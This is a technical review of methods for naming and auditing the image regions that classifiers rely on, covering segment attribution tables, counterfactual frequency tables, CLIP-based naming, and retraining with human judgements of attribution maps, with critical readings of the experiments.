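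Open-vocabulary segmentation doesn't need a fixed list of labels. The user types words such as "flash light" or "orange stripe", and the model returns a mask of the pixels belonging to each match it finds. DINO-X can also name objects without being given any words. Grounded SAM adds names to the outlines from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which doesn't label anything by default. With these models, an auditor can turn attribution maps into a table of named regions without hiring annotators. If the user supplies the words, nobody has to reconcile different terms for the same thing.

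### Segment Attribution Tables

James Hinns and David Martens propose such a table in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. For each picture, they compute an attribution map and a set of named masks, then average the map's scores inside each mask. If A(x, y) is the score of a pixel and segment i contains Z_i pixels, the segment's mean attribution is

ā_i = (1/Z_i) · Σ A(x, y), summed over the pixels of segment i.

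Some attribution methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the class. Hinns and Martens therefore take the absolute value of ā_i after averaging, and rank the segments from highest to lowest. They call the result a Segment Attribution Table (SAT). Suppose an ambulance picture has three segments of only a few pixels each:

| Segment | Pixel scores | Mean | Absolute value | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
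| flash light | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| side panel | −0.3, −0.2, −0.4, −0.3 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 2 |
| stripe | 0.6, −0.5, 0.4, −0.6, 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3 |

The stripe ranks last because its positive and negative scores nearly cancel. Taking absolute values before averaging would raise its score to 0.46, above the side panel. Hinns and Martens average first so that segments whose pixels agree in sign rank above those with mixed, noisy signs. This works well for stray specks. But a gradient's sign can also depend on whether something is lighter or darker than its surroundings, so an orange and white stripe might lose most of its score even if the network relies on it.

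Taking the absolute value also hides the direction of the effect. The side panel ranks second although its pixels lower the "ambulance" score. An auditor who wants to know what lowers a class's score also needs the signed mean.

Dividing a segment's total score by its number of pixels favours small, high-scoring segments. A flash light of 200 pixels with a mean score of 0.8 outranks a stripe of 2,000 pixels with a mean of 0.2, although the stripe's total score is 400 and the light's is 160. The tables also record each segment's total, size and position, so a user can check for this.

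To describe a class, Hinns and Martens combine the tables of many pictures, which may not all contain the same segments. Relative aggregation averages a segment's values only over the pictures in which the segmentation model found it. Absolute aggregation covers all the pictures, and where a segment is missing, it gets a mean attribution of zero and the rank after the last segment found. Suppose a watermark ranks first in 20 of 100 horse pictures, and the other 80 contain 11 other segments but no watermark. Its average rank is 1 with relative aggregation, but

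(20 · 1 + 80 · 12) / 100 = 9.8

with absolute aggregation.

Relative aggregation is therefore better for finding rare shortcuts. An average over three pictures means little, though, so Hinns and Martens print the number of pictures beside each segment. Absolute aggregation gives every segment a value in every picture, which their significance tests need.

A SAT records how strongly the map highlighted each thing and needs no threshold, unlike SECA's concept table. But it describes one class at a time, so the auditor needs a second table to check whether "wheel" ranks as high for vans as for ambulances.

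### The origin of the measure

Hinns and Martens took the mean attribution measure from an earlier study of skin photographs. In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks that diagnose skin lesions rely on the ink that marks biopsy sites. Ink appeared in 58% of their melanoma pictures and 48% of their mole pictures. They trained a segmentation network to find the ink, using 300 masks that software drew by colour and they checked by eye. Then they averaged the attribution scores over the inked pixels for each of seven diagnoses.

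One network was trained on the original pictures and another on a selection in which ink was equally common in every diagnosis. The variance of the ink scores across diagnoses fell from 0.007 in the first network to 0.003 in the second, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.33). With only seven diagnoses, the test had little chance of detecting a change.

Pfau and colleagues got a clearer result from a test that didn't use attribution maps. They replaced everything except the ink with a uniform colour, which hid the lesion. The original network still gave the same diagnosis for 52% of the pictures. The network trained on the balanced selection changed its answer to "other" for 79%, which is more sensible when there is nothing to diagnose. The original network therefore probably did rely on ink, although the attribution scores alone were not enough to show it.

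Hinns and Martens object that a score for a single segment is hard to interpret. An average of 15 for ink, for example, is uninformative without the lesion's score or another network's score to compare it with. SATs partly solve this by ranking many segments of the same picture. Comparing networks is still difficult because their scores may be on different scales. Pfau and colleagues found different distributions of scores for two networks that were about equally confident in their predictions, and concluded that each network's scores should be normalised separately.

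### Chihuahuas, rock walls and watermarks

Hinns and Martens first applied their method to VGG-16, using 100 pictures each of Chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras. They had ChatGPT propose 12 segments typical of each class, edited the lists, and gave them to DINO-X. For Chihuahuas, the eyes had the best average rank, and the other leading segments were also parts of the dog's face. The ranks of the ears and the head did not differ significantly.

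This seems a reasonable way to recognise a Chihuahua, but part of the result could come from the procedure. Hinns and Martens enlarged every mask by two pixels on each side, because attribution maps tend to give their highest scores to the edges of segments. This changes small segments most: if an eye is 10 by 10 pixels, the enlarged mask is 14 by 14, and nearly half of it lies outside the eye. For a head of 100 by 100 pixels, the added border is less than 8% of the mask. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights, as in Adebayo and colleagues' test, would show whether the eyes come first even without training.

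Six attribution methods gave similar rankings for the Chihuahua, but Hinns and Martens warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. All six used the same masks and absolute aggregation, so any segment that DINO-X often missed ranked near the bottom under every method.

Hinns and Martens next used a dataset of six actions whose training pictures show each action against a typical background, such as a rock wall for climbing or water for diving. They trained one network on these pictures and another on a mixture that included some test pictures with other backgrounds. For each network, they then listed the seven segments with the highest mean attribution for climbing, diving and fishing. "Person" was more important in the second network for all three actions, while "rock", "water" and "sea" were generally less important. Even so, "person" came first in only one of the six lists.

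The result is in the expected direction, but the second network also learned from randomly cropped and flipped pictures, which may have contributed to the change. Hinns and Martens don't report how accurately either network classified pictures with unusual backgrounds, so there is no separate measure of how much the bias decreased.

The watermark experiment provides the best evidence. Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures. The watermarks varied in text but not in colour or size. They varied the share of zebra training pictures with a watermark and tested each network on clean and watermarked versions of the same test pictures. For the SATs, they replaced "neck", the least important of the 12 zebra segments, with "watermark".

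The watermark stood out clearly in the tables once about 15% of the zebra training pictures had one. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%, when the watermark's average rank was about 2.3 and the networks' accuracy on the two versions of the test set differed by only 3.6 percentage points. At the highest shares, the rank improved to about 1.5 and the difference grew to 50 points, with every watermarked zebra classified correctly and every clean one classified as a horse. At lower shares, the networks had also learned real features, and the eyes ranked high throughout.

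This test adds a control that SECA's tests with text stamps lacked by keeping the test pictures and their watermarks the same while changing the training data. If the maps had highlighted the watermark only because text has sharp edges, its rank should not have improved as watermarks became more common in training. The experiment covers only two classes and one simple cue, but it shows that the attribution scores change with what the network learned.

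The researchers already knew about the watermark, though, and prompted DINO-X to detect it. An auditor who didn't suspect a watermark would have used the original 12 words, and the watermark would not have appeared in the table. The experiment therefore supports using SATs for validation questions but not for exploration questions.

People also remain involved in less obvious ways. Hinns and Martens removed segments from ChatGPT's suggestions that were too abstract or that DINO-X couldn't detect. They also looked through the ImageNet pictures and discarded those with wrong labels or several possible subjects. They acknowledge that prompting a segmentation model in this way requires expert oversight. If DINO-X chose the names itself, it could find things that nobody had thought of, but it might outline a whole ambulance instead of its lights and stripes.

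### Names from hand-labelled parts

Other researchers take the words from a short list of parts, which people mark on a small share of the pictures. In *Beyond Local Explanations* (2025), annotators labelled 15% of the pictures in a bird dataset and a car dataset. The car labels were door, screen, headlight, mirror, back screen, wheel, hood, bumper and background. For each remaining picture, software finds a similar labelled one, cuts the new picture into 60 patches, and copies the labels over by matching the network's features.

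Instead of using an attribution map, the method then looks for the smallest sets of parts that keep the class score at 95% or more of its original value when the rest of the picture is blurred. The headlight and hood might be enough for one picture of a car, and the wheel and door for another. Software then builds a list of rules for the class by repeatedly choosing the set that explains the most pictures not yet covered.

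This can show whether the classifier needs several concepts together, while Cramér's V in SECA's table shows only how often they occur with the label. If the cross and the flash light together preserve the "ambulance" score but neither does so alone, the classifier needs both, at least in that picture.

The rules covered 99.3% of the test pictures of cars, meaning that at least one sufficient set of parts in each of these pictures matched a rule. Nine labels allow only 511 combinations, and the list of rules can contain many of them. One car model needed 17 rules, which is hardly a summary when the dataset has on average only about 42 training pictures per model. Coverage is also weak evidence that the software copied the labels correctly, because a bumper that it always mistakes for a hood can match a rule just as easily. Coverage was lower for indoor and outdoor scenes, where the labels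 include 150 kinds of object. For "kitchen", the rule "background, cabinet, wall" covered 15% of the training pictures but only 3% of the test pictures.

### Names from CLIP

CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, represents pictures and text as points in the same space, where a picture lies close to words that describe it. *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this space to name the channels of an ordinary image classifier. For each channel j, it collects the pictures that activate the channel most and least, and represents them in CLIP's space. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the direction p_j that best separates the two groups.

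To explain one prediction, they add up the directions of all the channels,

T = Σ w_j · a_j · p_j,

where a_j is the channel's average activation in the picture and w_j its weight from a method such as Grad-CAM. Software then looks for a few words whose positions in CLIP's space combine to approximate T. It penalises long lists and words with similar meanings, so the answer won't consist of "red", "reddish" and "crimson". The words come from a vocabulary that ChatGPT helped compile.

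When a heatmap highlights a patch on an ambulance, the patch may matter for its colour or its shape, and TextCAM is meant to distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues tested it on computer-generated pictures of red and blue cubes and balls. They trained two classifiers on the same features, one to recognise shape and the other colour. In their example pictures, the two heatmaps looked almost identical because both covered the object. But TextCAM gave the right word in all 100 test pictures per classifier, such as "ball" for the shape classifier and "red" for the colour classifier. Yellow cylinders included in some pictures as distractors caused no errors. The vocabulary had only six words, so the test was much easier than describing a photograph.

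Another experiment used photographs, clip art, sketches and quick drawings. For networks trained on sketches and quick drawings, TextCAM mostly returned shape words, while clip art led to more colour words. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations are faithful. But sketches contain little colour, so the pictures that activate a channel most and least can't differ much in colour, whatever the network does. Many of these results would probably look the same for a network that had learned something else.

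They also trained a classifier on shapes that usually had a particular colour, then switched off 175 channels, out of the network's 2,048, that carried colour information. Its accuracy on pictures with balanced colours rose from 75.7% to 84.3%. But they chose the channels with a separate colour classifier, so the gain isn't evidence for TextCAM's words. Removing a shortcut also can't fully explain the results, because accuracy rose even on pictures with the original link between colour and shape, where colour is a useful cue.

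The method has a weakness similar to one in SECA's annotation task, because CLIP receives whole pictures when it names a channel, just as SECA's workers see the whole photograph. If a channel responds to flash lights and most pictures with flash lights also show a street, the best word for the difference may be "street".

### Names from a brain atlas

In medicine, an anatomical atlas can supply names for the highlighted regions. Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, trained networks to recognise three types of brain tumour in 4,834 scans. They kept the brightest part of each attribution map and laid it over an atlas of brain regions. They then gave three language models the predicted tumour type and the share of the highlighted area in each region, and each model wrote a report in the style of a radiologist.

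The highlighted areas matched the tumours poorly. The best attribution method reached an average Dice score of 0.384. This score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so if two regions of equal size have that score, 38% of each region's pixels lie in the other. The figure is too favourable, because the researchers tried many thresholds on each scan and kept the one that best matched the true tumour outline, which nobody would have in practice.

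The atlas adds its own errors because the software resizes the atlas slice to the scan's dimensions but doesn't adjust it to the shape of the patient's brain, where a tumour may have displaced tissue. A precise name such as "insular cortex" can therefore give a false impression of accuracy.

Nguezet and colleagues evaluated the reports only for varied vocabulary, readability and coherence, and acknowledge that no radiologist assessed them. This matters because a sample report makes a claim that fits the predicted diagnosis but is not supported by the attribution map. The report states that the highlighted regions lie near the brain's surface and meninges (the membranes around the brain), which supports a diagnosis of meningioma. The language model was not given the scan. It was given a file listing regions, dominated by the cingulate gyrus and the insular cortex, and nothing in the file mentioned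 the meninges.

### Names from captions

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses words from captions to study vision-language models such as CLIP, which can rank pictures by how well they match a text query. One model writes a caption for every picture, another extracts objects and descriptions of up to two words, and software merges terms with the same meaning. This gives a table of ones and zeros much like SECA's. The method then compares how often a term occurs in the highest-ranked pictures with how often it occurs in the whole collection.

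Parent and colleagues tested the method by turning half of a set of television pictures black and white and searching for "expensive". None of the 20 highest-ranked pictures was black and white. The chance of that would be about one in a million if the ranking ignored colour. The method also listed "black-and-white" as the strongest bias. An attribution map would have trouble showing such a cue.

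The biases also seem to come from the models rather than from one set of pictures. For the query "person", "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points more common in one model's top results than in a collection of face photographs. With a second collection, the difference was 16.8 points. The bias had the same direction in both collections for 14 of the 15 combinations of term and model that Parent and colleagues could compare.

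They also report an average AUROC of 0.93 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) for using 16 terms to predict whether a picture is among the top 5% for a query. Four methods adapted from earlier work mostly did worse. But the prediction uses the similarity between each picture and each term, presumably computed by the same vision-language model that produced the ranking, rather than the ones and zeros in the table. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that the captions were correct.

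Someone could apply the same procedure to an image classifier by comparing the captions of images that receive different predicted labels. Without attribution maps, though, the resulting table would include everything visible in the images, even things the classifier ignores. Captioning only the highlighted parts might help, if captioning models can describe such fragments accurately.

### Successors to ACE

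Research on automatic concept discovery has continued since ACE, but most of it doesn't produce descriptions in words. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* describes several ways to avoid the distortions that ACE introduces when it enlarges a segment and fills the space around it. ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) looks for recurring patterns in the network's activations for whole pictures. CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) looks for them in the activations for square patches, which need no filling.

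The paper's own method, HU-MCD, returns to using segments but gets them from SAM. It passes each segment's outline through the network with the image, so that most of what lies outside the segment doesn't affect the layers after the first. It then groups segments with similar activations into concepts. Each concept defines a set of directions in the network's last hidden layer, and the method calculates how much of the class score lies along these directions and how much is left over. In the paper's illustration, the concepts together account for 0.66 of the class score and the most important one for 0.17, so an auditor can see that about a third remains unexplained. SECA and ACE don't provide a figure for the unexplained part.

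The paper reports that HU-MCD's explanations were more precise and reliable than those of existing methods, based on experiments that included human participants. But as with ACE, a person still has to name each group of segments.

### How far software can replace people

The main advantage of software is that it makes an audit easier to repeat. With SECA, each further network requires about another 42 hours of crowd work. With SATs, the masks depend only on the pictures, so an auditor can reuse them for every network. Comparing two classifiers, or adding a control with random weights, requires only new attribution maps. Reusing the masks also means that any difference between the tables must come from the maps and not from annotators who chose different words.

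Software still misses things and reports things that aren't there. Parent and colleagues argue that such errors don't reverse a bias. Suppose the captioning model mentions an object in a share α of the pictures that contain it and a share β of those that don't. The difference that the table shows is then, on average,

observed difference = (α − β) · true difference.

If α is 0.7 and β is 0.1, a true difference of 30 points shrinks to 18. The difference keeps its direction as long as α is larger than β.

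The argument requires α and β to be the same in both groups of pictures, but they may differ in an audit of ambulances and vans. Suppose 60% of both kinds of vehicle have a stripe. If the software finds 90% of the bright stripes on ambulances but only 50% of the pale ones on vans, the table will list a stripe for 54% of the ambulances and 30% of the vans. With equally large classes, Cramér's V is 0.24, above the cut-off that Balayn and colleagues use for noise, although the true difference is zero. Human annotators could make the same mistake, but several workers with different habits may notice different stripes. A single model will probably miss the same kind of stripe throughout, and adding pictures won't correct the error.

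The software's vocabulary also limits what an audit can find. SECA's workers could write any word, but a SAT with 12 prompted segments covers only those 12, and a list of nine car parts doesn't include a date stamp. Captions are less restricted, but model-generated captions cover what people usually mention about a picture, which may not include a blurred corner or a small watermark.

In unfamiliar domains, people have to do more of the work. Pfau and colleagues had to prepare masks before software could find ink on skin. Zhao and colleagues built their vocabulary for bird species from a list of attributes, such as bill shape and throat colour, that other people had compiled. An auditor of industrial X-rays may have neither a suitable segmentation model nor such a list.

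None of the experiments described here had people and software name the same attribution maps. Parent and colleagues ran the nearest check, finding that the frequencies of their caption terms closely followed existing labels for types of jewellery. But that check involved no attribution maps, and "ring" and "necklace" are easy words.

*Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models* provides public image sets that include the attribution maps people labelled. A researcher could run an open-vocabulary segmentation model on the same pictures, build a second concept table, and compare the two sets of typicality scores. An auditor can make a smaller comparison by having crowd workers label 50 random pictures, which would take about seven hours at the pace of SECA's workers. Fifty pictures are too few to measure weak associations, but they should be enough to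 reveal a common object that the software keeps missing or a word that nobody had put on the list.

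## Confirming and correcting a suspected bias

When Balayn and colleagues ran SECA on photographs of lobsters, sharks and tench, "water" was associated with the label "shark". An association does not establish a cause, so an auditor who suspects that the classifier relies on water has to change the water in the images and see whether the prediction changes.

Suppose the classifier labels 100 photographs "shark". An auditor uses software to replace the water in each one with sand, leaving the shark unchanged, and runs the classifier again. If 40 of the photographs lose the label, water seems to matter. But the software may also have damaged the shark's outline or left odd textures behind. To check, the auditor can replace the original water with newly generated water. If that changes ten labels, the editing alone explains about ten of the 40 lost labels, and the missing water explains about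 30. The auditor can also put water behind other animals, such as lobsters. If their label changes to "shark", the water can affect the label more than the animal does.

This tests the suspicion more directly than adding noise to the background, as Singla and colleagues did, because noise leaves the water visible.

### Counterfactual frequency tables

Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, count such flips for every named thing in a set of pictures. A counterfactual here is an edited picture that gets a different label from the original. The procedure has five steps:

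1. A segmentation model divides a picture into regions and names them.
2. Software edits one region by blurring it, shifting its colour or having an image generator fill it with something else.
3. The classifier labels the edited picture.
4. If the label has changed, the software records the region's name and both labels.
5. After repeating this for every region and picture, the software adds up the flips for each name.

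For a name *l*, the result is

CoF(l) = Σ_x Σ_j 1(region j of picture x has the name l, and editing it changes the label),

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The simplest demonstration used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with a different colour for each digit. Changing the background to the next digit's colour changed the classifier's prediction for every image. An attribution map could have shown that the background mattered, but not that its colour did.

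The formula gives a count, but the published tables show percentages with three different denominators, and the choice of denominator can change which feature ranks first. In an experiment on ImageNet's rowing boat images, Hinns and Martens used an image generator to replace rivers and seas with grass, then ran a ResNet-50 on the edited images. Rivers accounted for 55.1% of the changes in the predicted label and seas for 44.9%. But replacing a sea changed the label more often (71.5% of the time) than replacing a river (68.8%). Rivers accounted for more of the changes only because the images contained about 1.3 times as many of them.

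Flip rates of about 70% suggest that the network relies heavily on water, but the experiment had no control for the effects of the editing itself. In one picture, the generator also altered the passengers' faces and added text over the grass. The network had 1,000 labels to choose from, so a flip could be a change to a similar class, as when it labeled one boat a "tub".

### A watermark that few pictures contain

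Hinns and Martens also trained a network to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark on 10% of the horse pictures. The table gives some of the results for the training pictures.

| Region | Flips as a share of all pictures | Flips as a share of pictures with the region |
|---|---|---|
| tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| grass | 4.6% | below 15% |
| watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| banner | 1% or less | 23.8% |
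| rock | 1% or less | 21.7% |

The watermark ranks seventh in the full list when the denominator is all pictures, because only about 5% of them had one. It ranks first when the denominator is only the pictures in which the software found a watermark. An auditor looking for rare shortcuts therefore needs the second column.

The watermark's lead is small, though. ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per class, so about 130 had a watermark, and the 95% margin of error on 24.5% is about seven points either way. The ranking also partly compares two kinds of editing, because the image generator filled in the watermarks while a blur covered the other regions. Someone who hadn't planted the watermark could not have told from this table that it mattered more than banners or rocks. The segmentation model also needed the word "watermark" as a prompt, as it did in the later watermark experiment.

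Another table divides the flips by the watermark's position, with 29.6% in the bottom left corner, 25.9% in the top left and 22.2% in each corner on the right. Hinns and Martens read this as a slight skew to the left that deserves further analysis. These percentages could come from as few as 27 flips (eight, seven, six and six), so the skew may well be due to chance.

### Pictures whose label does not change

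About three quarters of the pictures kept their label when the watermark was removed. The network may still have used the watermark in many of them, since the horse itself could be enough to keep the label. Counting only label changes misses edits that lower the class score without changing the top class. Recording the drop in score as well would capture these edits and needs no extra classification.

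Editing one region at a time also misses cues that can replace each other, such as two lights on an ambulance's roof. Software could edit regions in pairs, but the number of classifications rises quickly. With ten regions in each of 300 pictures, editing single regions requires 3,000 new classifications, and editing every pair requires another 13,500. If an image generator makes the edits, it has to produce a new picture for each classification.

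The result also depends on the kind of edit. Hinns and Martens point out that blurring snow or still water may have little effect, while blurring fur can change it a great deal. This may explain why blurring caused few flips for some classes in their experiment on pictures of six actions with typical backgrounds, which they later reused for Segment Attribution Tables. For climbing, blurred rock caused 46.2% of the flips, but in three of the other five classes the most influential region caused only two, six and seven flips. In two of those three classes, that region was water. The network labelled 99.43% of the training pictures correctly, but only 21.41% of test pictures with different backgrounds. Hinns and Martens attribute this gap to shortcuts, which the blur may have failed to reveal. However, a network that had memorised its training pictures would also do badly on new ones.

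Counterfactuals are always correct and faithful in the sense that the classifier does give the edited picture another label. But the auditor wants to know what caused the change, and an edit can change the label just because it looks unnatural. Segment Attribution Tables avoid unnatural edits, but they don't test cause and effect directly.

### Retraining on yes-or-no answers

Once an auditor has confirmed a bias, a developer can try to remove it. Hinns and Martens suggest adding edited pictures to the training data. Another approach is to have people judge the attribution maps and then retrain the network on their judgements. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) developed one such method, CRAYON, in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*. It needs only a yes or a no for each map.

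In one experiment, a network classified pictures of birds as waterbirds or landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of the landbirds had land. Lee and colleagues computed a Grad-CAM map for each of the 4,795 pictures and asked two online workers, "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" They counted a map as relevant if both workers said yes and irrelevant if both said no. They did not use a map in the retraining if the workers disagreed.

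Let M be the original network's map of a picture and M′ the map during retraining, both scaled so that their highest score is 1. The retraining minimises

L = Σ L_pred + (α/|R|) · Σ_R Σ M′(1 − M) + (β/|I|) · Σ_I Σ M′M,

where L_pred is the usual penalty for wrong labels, R and I are the sets of pictures with relevant and irrelevant maps, and the inner sums run over the cells of each map. The constants α and β set the strength of the two map penalties. Suppose a map is irrelevant because it gives the water a score of 0.9 and the bird 0.1. If the new map gives one cell of water 0.8, the penalty for that cell is 0.72 (before multiplying by β). The same score on a cell of the bird costs only 0.08. For relevant maps, the penalty works the other way and keeps the highlight where it was.

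In a second version of CRAYON, workers see three image patches that strongly activate a unit of the network and say whether each patch shows the bird's body. The software then switches off the units for which most answers were no (1,034 in this network) and retrains the last layer.

Lee and colleagues also tested CRAYON on a network that recognises smiles, trained on pictures in which nearly all the black-haired people smiled and nearly all the blond people did not. The third network sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories. Across all three datasets, 5,893 people answered questions. "Worst group" in the table means the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and cue, such as waterbirds on land.

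| Test | Original | Maps | Units | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, worst group | 28.4% | 72.3% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| Birds, average of groups | 72.1% | 85.2% | 83.1% | 86.0% |
| Smiles, worst group | 32.6% | 83.3% | 69.5% | 84.4% |
| Nine categories, shuffled backgrounds | 78.3% | 80.9% | 78.6% | 81.7% |

This is good evidence that people's judgements of attribution maps can improve a classifier, because the test doesn't depend on the maps and measures accuracy on pictures where the shortcut fails. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, since the bird network's worst-group accuracy was only 22.5% after longer training without the answers.

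The method also needs few answers. With answers for only 500 bird pictures, the map version reached 69.7% accuracy for the worst group and 83.6% on average. (The paper's text swaps these figures, but worst-group accuracy can't exceed the average.) Answers about one network's maps can also help another network. When Lee and colleagues used them to retrain five networks of a different type, their average worst-group accuracy on the birds rose from 66.2% to 76.7%.

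Maps that people labeled relevant were more useful than those they labeled irrelevant. Using only the relevant maps gave 67.4% accuracy on the worst group of birds, compared with 46.6% using only the irrelevant ones. This makes sense because an irrelevant label rules out one region but doesn't indicate which of the others contains the bird.

Lee and colleagues report that CRAYON did better than 12 other methods, including some that require people to draw boxes or outlines. It clearly beat boxes on the worst group of birds, where boxes reached 66.4%. But boxes averaged 85.9%, slightly above the map version of CRAYON and about equal to the combined version.

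Workers don't have to name the shortcut, but somebody has to know what the network should rely on to write the question. Like core and spurious labels, the answers wouldn't correct a classifier that recognised ambulances only by an orange stripe. Switching off units works less well with many classes, because a unit that is irrelevant to one class may be relevant to another. Lee and colleagues attribute the small gain on the nine categories to this.

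### Training with core masks

Core Risk Minimization uses the masks from Salient ImageNet, which mark the parts of each picture that belong to the object. Singla and colleagues train the network to give the right label even when noise covers everything else:

minimise the average of ℓ( f(x + z ⊙ (1 − c)), y ).

Here x is a picture with the correct label y, f is the network, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The mask c is 1 on the object's core features and 0 elsewhere, so the random noise z affects only the area outside the core. If a picture has no mask, c is 1 everywhere and the method reduces to ordinary training.

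The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on 1,054,221 pictures. Networks that saw noise in every batch of pictures adapted to it and did worse on clean pictures, so the researchers left it out of a random half of the batches. They also tried a penalty on the gradient outside the core,

L_sal = ‖ (1 − c) ⊙ ∇_x ℓ(f(x), y) ‖²,

which discourages the network from reacting to small changes there. The results are averages over four training runs.

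| Training | Clean pictures | Noise outside the core | Noise on the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| With noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| With gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| With both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

The combined method raised accuracy by almost 12 points on pictures with noise outside the core. On clean pictures it raised accuracy by about half a point, which is less than the variation between runs of ordinary training.

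The 12-point gain is less impressive than it looks because the networks were trained with the same kind of noise that the test uses. Greater tolerance of noise can't fully explain the gain, since it should also have raised accuracy with noise on the core, and that accuracy fell. But the networks may have learned to ignore any noisy region, which would improve the second column and worsen the third. Such a network could still use water to recognise sharks in an ordinary photograph. The gradient penalty is a fairer test because it involves no noise, and on its own it added only 2.4 points. Comparing accuracy on natural photographs with and without the cue, as Wang and colleagues later recommended for measuring such biases, would be more convincing.

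### Whether developers find the faults

In the experiments with CRAYON, the researchers knew the shortcut in advance, but a developer usually has to find it first. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each to look for faults in a classifier of ten bird species. Six had developed at most one computer vision model, five had less than four years' experience, and seven had more.

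The researchers had deliberately introduced several faults through their choice of pictures. For example, every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, but some test pictures did not. Participants used an interface with SmoothGrad maps, SECA's lists of concepts, a table of the classifier's errors, and a page describing how an expert would recognise each species. They could also query the concepts.

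Participants scored one point for identifying a fault and proposing a sensible correction, and half a point for identifying the fault alone. The average score was 3.5 and the highest was 7. For example, the classifier had learned to recognise pine grosbeaks by the males' red colour and confused the yellow females with American goldfinches, so participants suggested making the two sexes separate classes.

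Practitioners can find planted faults with these tools, but the study had no control group, so they might find as many without them. The researchers also raised four particular failures with each participant after a period of free exploration, which probably helped.

Participants mostly started from the classifier's errors. Unless prompted, they did not think to look for correct predictions made for the wrong reasons, such as recognising hooded mergansers by the water around them. Accuracy figures do not show these faults, which SECA should help to reveal. Some participants found such faults by chance, and five used the list of concepts for the whole dataset to question features such as "cactus" and "water".

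No participant considered that the attribution maps might be noisy, and only four questioned whether the concept lists described the model faithfully. Some formed a hypothesis from very few pictures and proposed a correction without checking it. Half never used the query function, which was a convenient way to test such a hypothesis. A warning beside each result, with the number of pictures it was based on, might have prevented some of these mistakes.

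Developers can also compare what a classifier uses with what it should use. *What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) does this for "unknown unknowns", pictures that a classifier labels wrongly but with high confidence. In one example, a network mistook a kitchen for a conference room. Some workers listed the things that identify the room, such as the oven and the sink, and others named what the attribution map highlighted, a chair and the ceiling. The list of identifying things helps explain errors in which the network missed something, which SECA's table can't show.

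The system then flags similar pictures that the network labels with high confidence. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report that it detected such errors 31% better than earlier methods and found two to three errors for every picture people annotated.

*A System for Model Diagnosis centered around Human Computation* (Nawar, 2023) applied a similar comparison to a network trained on pictures in which sharks always appeared in water. The system found that the network often recognised sharks by the water alone, or by the water together with a fin or part of the head. But software simulated the workers, using annotations prepared in advance, so this doesn't show that a real crowd would reach the same result.

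The participants in the 2022 study proposed corrections, but nobody retrained the bird classifier to test them. Han, Dong and Demartini did retrain a model in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*. They added crowd labels for pictures the model had confidently misclassified, and report significantly better predictions. But labelling those pictures doesn't require anyone to identify the cue that caused the errors. A developer could test the participants' proposals by retraining the bird classifier with Gila woodpeckers photographed away from cacti, then measuring its accuracy on new pictures without a cactus.
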